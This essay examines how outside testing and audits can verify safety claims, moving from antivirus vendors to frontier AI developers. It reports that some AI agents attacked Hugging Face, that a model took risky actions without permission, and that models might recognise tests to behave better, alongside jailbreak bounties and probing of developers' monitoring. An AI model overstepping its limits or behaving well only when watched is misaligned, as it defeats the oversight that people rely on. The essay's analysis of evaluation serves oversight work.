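1 − (1 − 0.36)⁴ ≈ 83%

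The vendor could then quote "100% protection" in its advertising from an accurate report by an honest laboratory and keep the other three reports to itself. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to announce each test before starting it and publish every result.

### When a false claim becomes illegal

Even if a vendor does not consent to testing, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can protect buyers by acting against a company that deceives them about what its product does. In November 2024 it brought such a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through weapons scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. Evolv had advertised that its Express scanner used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, and that the scanner was more accurate and efficient than a metal detector.

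A research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's scanner in 2021 and published a favourable report. In 2022 the BBC reported that a fuller, private version showed the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. Evolv argued that publishing the details of a security system's weaknesses helps people who want to cause harm. That is a fair reason to withhold a method of getting a knife through, but a failure rate helps an attacker much less, and a school needs it to decide whether to buy the scanner.

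In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a school and stabbed another student. According to the FTC, the school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv had advertised both high detection and few false alarms, but it faced the same trade-off between them as the makers of a static detector.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid no fine. The order forbids the company from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons or ignore harmless items, how they compare with metal detectors, or their test results. It also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their multi-year contracts. This was a useful remedy, but it came two years after the stabbing.

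A week later the FTC announced a case involving a robustness claim in the strict sense. IntelliVision, which makes face-recognition software, had claimed that nobody could trick its system with a photograph or video of another person's face. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim and for its claims of high accuracy and freedom from racial and gender bias. The settlement bars IntelliVision from making such claims without reliable tests to support them.

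The IntelliVision case rightly puts the burden of supporting a claim on the company that makes it. The FTC only had to show that IntelliVision could not back up its claim, and did not have to break the system. The same reasoning could apply to an endpoint vendor that promises resistance to attackers, if the promise is specific enough to be false. "Adversary-hardened" is probably too vague. Neither settlement gives outsiders the right to test the product or publish their findings, so customers still depend on the seller's own evidence until a regulator asks to see it.

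## Outside checks on AI developers' safety claims

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also make claims that their customers can't easily check. They claim that a model gives criminals little real help, for instance with a biological weapon. They claim that their safeguards stop people from extracting such help, which is a robustness claim in the same sense as an antivirus vendor's. They also claim that the model does not deceive or work against its users. Endpoint vendors never had to make that last claim, because a static detector cannot recognize when somebody is testing it.

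### Where developers make their claims

A system card, or model card, is released with a new model and describes tests of its abilities and risks. A safety framework states which abilities would be dangerous and what the developer will do if a model gains them. A risk report argues that the danger from the developer's current models is acceptable.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In the same month, Google reported in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level above it. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, lists in its *Scheming research* the tests it contributed to OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. They covered strategic deception, sabotage and scheming,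 which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend.

AI developers also admit failures more readily than antivirus vendors did. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on an attack by its own autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cylance left the two files its product missed out of its announcement of the SE Labs test. But AI developers still decide which tests to run and which results to publish.

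Some recent claims are precise enough to test, unlike "adversary-hardened". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four that OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess. OpenAI claims that training did not encourage its models to subvert its controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The claim about internal use is the hardest to check, because the records would look the same if an attempt had gone unnoticed.

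### Tests of safeguards

Anthropic ran an unusually open test of a robustness claim in February 2025. It had built classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers, to stop its Claude model from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In an earlier private trial, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 outside participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

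Anthropic then built a version practical enough for customers to use. In its internal tests with 10,000 automated attacks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for harmless questions by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic opened this version to a week of public testing, with eight levels of one question each. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

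The two trials are hard to compare because the product had changed and the public testers needed answers to fewer questions. Fewer false alarms plausibly left more room for attackers, as they do with a static detector. The internal tests used a fixed set of attacks, so blocking 95.6% of them showed no more about robustness than the same figure did in SE Labs' test of Cylance's old model.

Government institutes have also tested developers' safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in a model released six months later. Developers could fairly claim that their safeguards were improving, but not that attackers could no longer get past them. Measuring the time needed to find a jailbreak is more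 useful than a yes-or-no verdict because it shows how much work an attacker has to do.

In 2025, the institute's US counterpart, CAISI, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. OpenAI said an attack using the flaws worked about half the time and that it had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI ran the product on its own servers, so unlike Cylance, it did not have to update customers' computers.

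Other checks have supported the developers. The UK institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research during simulated work inside an AI company and confirmed no case of sabotage. It could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so the result is weaker evidence for GPT-5. The institute also examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real use, since a model that can tell the difference might behave well only when tested.

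OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat reports that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks and that OpenAI's o3 showed better alignment than Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate a rival's strengths. Both companies had agreed to the comparison, unlike Sophos and Cylance.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose low risk. METR reads each report, including any passages that Anthropic withholds from the public, asks for further evidence and judges whether the conclusion follows.

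The first review concerned Anthropic's 2025 claim, as METR summarises it, that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was "very low but not negligible". METR (2025) obtained additional non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and found that, on balance, public reasons justified the redactions. Anthropic revised its report several times during the process, and METR revised its review. The process probably improved the published report, but the public could not easily see what had been wrong with the drafts.

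METR handled this differently in 2026 by publishing both its review of the version it first received and an updated review. Its review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) found the evidence generally clear. For that review, METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public sabotage report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. Its May review of the February risk report drew on the same material but was much more critical.

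Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse and that people are bad at estimating such effects. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before automating it completely.

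METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish that the risk was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim from that evidence alone. It still agreed with the claim, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation supported it. A seller's safety claim can therefore be correct even if the seller hasn't shown that it is. METR recommended better surveys and other sources of evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

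The next report led to a disagreement over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

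The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it omitted how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

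METR also made its own estimate. Over eleven weeks from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

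METR's figure covers acceleration from every cause, whereas Anthropic's sentence was about AI alone. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI by itself would bring the rate to roughly

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old one, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim. But METR's range is so wide that AI's contribution could also be well above two. The outside check made the claim more informative without settling whether it was true.

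METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable aim, and METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. But because the public cannot examine most of the evidence behind those conclusions, readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as a buyer trusts a laboratory's certificate.

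METR's review of several companies in early 2026 relied less on trust. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so that it could assess the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

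METR has also attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could have done serious damage there. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. The model may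 also detect that it is being tested. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that final testing could not have caught it.

Short visits also limit what outside investigators can check. When METR investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after an incident in 2026, it was due to spend two days on site. That was not enough, and OpenAI invited METR back twice to examine more data and run more experiments. METR got what it needed only because OpenAI agreed to the extra visits.

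In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports Anthropic's terms in Ukrainian, including its comparison with the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements in more detail.

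| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Payment | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff with company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Risks, incidents and safety practices | None for the assessment of August to October; free use of Anthropic's models | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks them justified |
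| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring data; approved employees | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | – | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions and delay, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, records and monitoring data from one large training run | Misaligned behaviour in that run; a further test of monitoring is planned | – | Independent report, subject to requests for redaction and delay |
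| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; a few models, including at least one internal one, and selected evaluations | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Editorial control, subject to redaction; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – | Will publish findings as the work proceeds |

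Anthropic's terms give METR the strongest position on paper. They limit redactions to narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. But METR's November report on acceleration came out under a broader rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so it doesn't show how the narrower terms will work. METR will have more freedom only if Anthropic interprets the categories narrowly.

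OpenAI's terms give less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees can't use this channel to report a problem quietly.

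OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. One of its staff said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools. That defence is partly convincing for a first pilot, and Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. AV-Comparatives' readers, by contrast, learn which products passed a test but seldom what the laboratory could not examine.

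Two of the restrictions could still keep serious findings from the public. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which at least warns readers. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though those may be its most capable. The board's safety committee will receive the full version.

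Goodfire differs from the others because its work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes this work but thinks it resembles contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence. Help with debugging is useful to OpenAI, but it counts as third-party verification only if Goodfire is free to report failures that OpenAI would rather keep private.

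Funding will matter more as outside evaluation grows. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for evaluators' access or reporting. At least one voluntary standard exists, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which Transluce plans to use to describe its working conditions.

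### Disclosure and verification in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

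The act also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, protects employees who raise concerns, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Regulators can act against an unsupported safety claim once they learn of it, as in the IntelliVision case, but the act does not require a third party to check the claim first.

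The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can do the testing themselves. Those who sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to using independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

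Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to help, but it does not have to do so for every model before release. California's act does not include this power to verify.

The US federal framework is formally voluntary. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), a June executive order called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government has since used other powers in a way that amounts to licensing. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Federal testers may therefore verify a good deal without the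 public learning what they found.

Companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling that pledge. Because each developer negotiates the terms of access, two companies can keep the pledge while allowing very different amounts of scrutiny.

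### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an evaluator who can only query a model learns too little. Queries can reveal a failure but rarely explain it, and if they reveal none, the evaluator may simply not have tried the right ones. An evaluator with white-box access can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and retrain a copy to check for hidden abilities. Documents, training data and conversations with staff help the evaluator decide where to look for problems.

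Experience with malware detectors supports only part of this argument. Kaspersky's attack on its own model showed that a well-informed attacker with enough queries may find many failures without seeing the model. But a language model, unlike a detector, might behave differently when tested, in which case even a very large number of harmless answers would be poor evidence of safety.

Developers reasonably object that giving outside evaluators deep access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Having evaluators work on site with the company's own computers reduces that risk, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have now chosen this approach. However, evaluators then depend on the company for equipment and, at OpenAI, for approval of staff.

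*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit could rule out. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they verify continuously and have enough access to detect a company that is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues treat the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

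Such levels would make two favourable reports easier to compare. A six-week review of selected tests and a year of unrestricted access might both find no serious problem, but the second finding would be much stronger. However, higher levels need more skilled evaluators and more cooperation from the developer. A company could also advertise its level as if it were a safety rating. The level describes only how thorough the check was, so an audit at the highest level could still conclude that the model was dangerous.

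## How far the product record carries over to AI developers

The record of endpoint security products is relevant to AI developers because in both markets sellers make claims that buyers cannot check. Economists have studied such markets for more than half a century. But malware detectors and language models are very different technologies, so the failure of Cylance's engine is no evidence against any particular claim by Anthropic or OpenAI.

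### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

The economist George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained why owners of good used cars don't sell them. Owners know whether their cars are any good and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The cars still on offer are then worse on average, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

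In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth

1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for something worth 0.75p, so there are no sales at any price.

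In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson used this argument to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. A vendor that spends heavily on making its detector robust can't charge more for it if buyers can't tell it from a rival's product advertised with the same claim, so the rival can skip the work without losing sales.

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objected that Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas security vendors often do not. Testing a burglar alarm shows that it beeps, but not that it will stop a burglar who looks for gaps in it. If neither side knows what works, Grigg argued, buyers copy each other, since a company is blamed less after a break-in if it did what everyone else did. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post that agrees with Grigg, cites a survey in which nearly every company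 rated its security controls equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. By the post's own account, the survey does not settle the disagreement with Anderson, because it shows only that buyers are ignorant.

The history of endpoint products suggests that vendors sometimes withhold what they know about a product's weaknesses and sometimes don't know about them. A vendor that buys several private tests and publishes only the best one knows something its customers don't. But Cylance's chief scientist seems to have learned from Skylight that the company's model gave too much weight to harmless-looking text. The two problems need different remedies. A disclosure rule can bring out a result that a seller is hiding, but if nobody has attacked the product, someone has to do so before there is a result to disclose.

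AI developers also choose which results to publish and sometimes make claims that their own evidence does not establish, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report.

### What the two markets have in common

Developers' safeguards face adaptive opponents, as endpoint products do. Anderson's paper has a calculation that shows why a seller's own testing, however extensive, is a weak answer to them. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours.)

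If language models have even roughly as many weaknesses, a developer can find and fix thousands of jailbreaks and still miss the one an attacker uses. Anderson allows that a single fix sometimes removes a large class of bugs. Anthropic's classifiers are an attempt at such a fix, and they made attacks much harder but not impossible.

In both markets, sellers also have a large say in who tests them and what the public learns. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations over outside evaluation, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. This is a real risk,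 but another person told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

Customers cannot check these safety claims themselves. A hospital that uses a language model can check whether it summarises records correctly, but not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon or behave differently when nobody is watching. Developers also have a financial reason to make confident claims. Reuters describes them as seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible share offerings, and admitting that nobody knows whether a safeguard will hold could make those valuations harder to reach.

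### Differences that favour the developers

Published bypasses are a biased sample, so their number doesn't show that most AI safety claims are false. The competitions and academic studies are less biased because they also counted failed attacks.

AI developers' good news about their own models is somewhat more believable when they also publish some bad news, because a seller that sometimes admits failure is less likely to be claiming success regardless of the facts. A developer that publishes some failures may still have others that it has not published or not looked for.

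The most useful difference is that many AI developers run their models on their own servers. Unlike Skylight, which had its own copy of Cylance's engine, someone attacking a hosted model has to send each attempt to the developer. The developer can notice a pattern, block the account and change the safeguards for every customer at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent.

But a developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download gives up this advantage completely. An attacker can then test attacks in private, remove safeguards and keep using the old version after the developer releases a better one. An unverified robustness claim therefore deserves more credit for a hosted model than for a downloadable one, provided the developer monitors use.

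### Differences that make claims harder to believe

Quick changes also make test results go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its model or the software around it. It says each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and should expire when those conditions change. SE Labs could test a May 2015 Cylance model three years later because the model had not changed. Customers of a hosted model may not know whether they are using the tested version.

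Many safety claims are also about a model's tendencies, for instance that it will not deceive its users. A malware tester can usually tell whether a file is harmful by running it, but it is much less clear what would prove that a model has no tendency to deceive. A large sample of ordinary use would be good evidence, even without an attacker, if the model behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. But a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

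Security products and language models also differ in who is harmed when they fail. Akerlof thought brand names helped with the problem of hidden quality partly because a disappointed customer can stop buying. A company that suffers a break-in can replace its endpoint product if it discovers what went wrong. If a criminal uses a language model to attack a third party, the victim may never have been the developer's customer, and so could not respond by no longer buying from it.

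Anderson illustrates how much this matters with an example from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. AI developers can face lawsuits and damage to their reputations, so they have some incentive to prevent harm. But a catastrophe could harm them far less than it harms everyone else.

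A developer that hosts its own model can watch attacks and respond, so its claim that safeguards make misuse difficult is more credible than a similar claim from the maker of an endpoint product. But its claim that the model has no hidden bad tendencies is less credible without outside evidence, because even an honest developer may not know about them.

### How much an announcement should change a buyer's mind

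Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how little a seller's word may be worth. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 possible safety claims are true, so that a buyer starts with a belief of 30% in any one of them. Sellers announce 95% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, since they may be mistaken or too optimistic. Buyers then hear 285 true claims and 490 false ones, and the chance that an announced claim is true is

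285/(285 + 490) ≈ 37%

The announcement has raised belief by only seven percentage points, because sellers would have announced most of the false claims too.

Now suppose that a third party gives every announced claim one test, which 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones pass. That leaves about 256 true claims and 98 false ones:

256.5/(256.5 + 98) ≈ 72%

The same test is worth far less if the seller can commission five independent runs and publish only the best. A true claim is almost certain to pass at least once. A false claim passes at least once with a probability of

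1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

so about 329 of the 490 false claims now come with a genuine certificate, and belief reaches only

285/(285 + 329) ≈ 46%

A true claim usually passes four or five of the five runs, and a false one passes about one. If the laboratory had to publish all five, a single pass would be strong evidence against the claim. Without that requirement, the seller could advertise the same pass as a success.

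The same arithmetic shows the value of candour. If sellers were willing to announce only 40% of their false claims instead of 70%, an announcement alone would raise belief to

285/(285 + 280) ≈ 50%

which is better than the selectively published test. Laws against unsupported claims can help in this way, without anyone testing a product, if sellers expect regulators to enforce them.

Nobody knows the real percentages for AI developers, so the example doesn't show how far to trust any of them. The example also assumes that the test measures what the seller claims. A test without an adaptive attacker, such as SE Labs' test of Cylance's old model, should barely change a buyer's belief in a robustness claim, no matter how independent the laboratory is.

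### An experiment with pollution auditors

Letting a company choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the audit, even when the law requires one. The best evidence comes from a field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, industrial plants there that could pollute heavily had needed an annual outside audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

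Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. This happened even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

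The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

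Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had readings repeated at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the repeated readings put 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

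The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, so hiring more honest people was not the only cause of the improvement. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from pay or repeated readings. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. AI evaluation already differs in one helpful way, since METR took no payment for its recent assessment of Anthropic. But Anthropic still chose METR, and an evaluator that wants to work with the company again has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

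Checking the auditors would be harder in AI, because there is no standard instrument for repeating a measurement of deception. One possible check is to give evaluators a model with a known flaw and see whether they find it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an earlier exercise of this kind, in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective and a team that could only query the model did not. A regulator could use such exercises to check auditors' skill, but not whether they report honestly on a client's real model.

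### Whether outside audits should be compulsory

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest published case for outside audits of AI developers. They argue that transparency alone is not enough, because some important details must stay confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors solve a similar problem by examining private records and publishing conclusions that investors can use. AI developers face less rigorous scrutiny than makers of many ordinary consumer products. In other industries, such scrutiny often began only after a major disaster, and waiting for one would be a mistake with a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

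They want audits to reach every frontier developer, which is also the best argument for making them compulsory, because a developer with something to hide has the strongest reason to refuse a voluntary audit. MITRE's evaluations of endpoint products show how quickly voluntary participation can shrink.

Voluntary investigations can also be very narrow. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved three researchers for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. The incident did not trigger California's reporting requirement because the law's definition of a critical incident is too narrow to include it.

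The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and set national rules for them, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

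The best objection to requiring audits by law is that the law could impose costs and risks while producing certificates that mean little. Supporters of audits accept the facts behind this objection. Brundage and colleagues concede that the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible, including the level at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Goyal and colleagues note that there are no clear standards for what makes an audit effective and that a company can manipulate the evidence it gives auditors. Deep access also increases the risk of leaks.

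Such certificates could even do harm. Anderson studied the Common Criteria, an official scheme for evaluating security products in which the vendor pays a licensed evaluator. He argued that this encouraged vendors to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions, and he found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. A certificate could also leave customers worse off after a failure, because a court might be less willing to order the vendor to hand over its documents. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it.

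Immature audit methods are a good reason to limit what the first compulsory audits claim, but a weaker reason for not requiring audits at all. Without compulsory audits, we would have to rely on tests by developers, who use the same immature methods and have a conflict of interest. Starting at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' levels, which matches the best current practice, would keep the audits' claims modest.

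The security risks of an audit depend on how much access it needs, which varies with the claim. Goyal and colleagues trained automated auditors for three tasks and varied their access, data and computing power. When auditors estimated whether a small model treated two groups differently, more data and computing power helped them more than seeing the model's internals. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response. To detect lies by four large language models, auditors needed some view of the internal calculations, but seeing more layers added little. The first two tasks used simple models, so the results may not hold for frontier systems. Still, they suggest that a law need not give every auditor full access. Auditors can examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as the current evaluators do.

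False assurance is the most serious of the three objections. Audits were compulsory under Gujarat's old system, yet auditors reported false results on a large scale. A law that only required AI developers to hire an auditor could produce the same outcome. The law would also need to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, make auditors' pay independent of their findings, and require someone else to check a sample of their work.

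It is unclear who should appoint the auditors instead. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such a body could bring expertise and steady funding, but developers might dominate it, much as security vendors outnumbered testers in AMTSO.

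A government body might come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some private evaluators have also faced attacks, over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement with strong views on AI risk.

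All of these candidates have outside interests, which is a reason to copy Gujarat's repeated readings as well as its random assignment. If a second team that answered to somebody else repeated part of each audit, it might expose a biased auditor.
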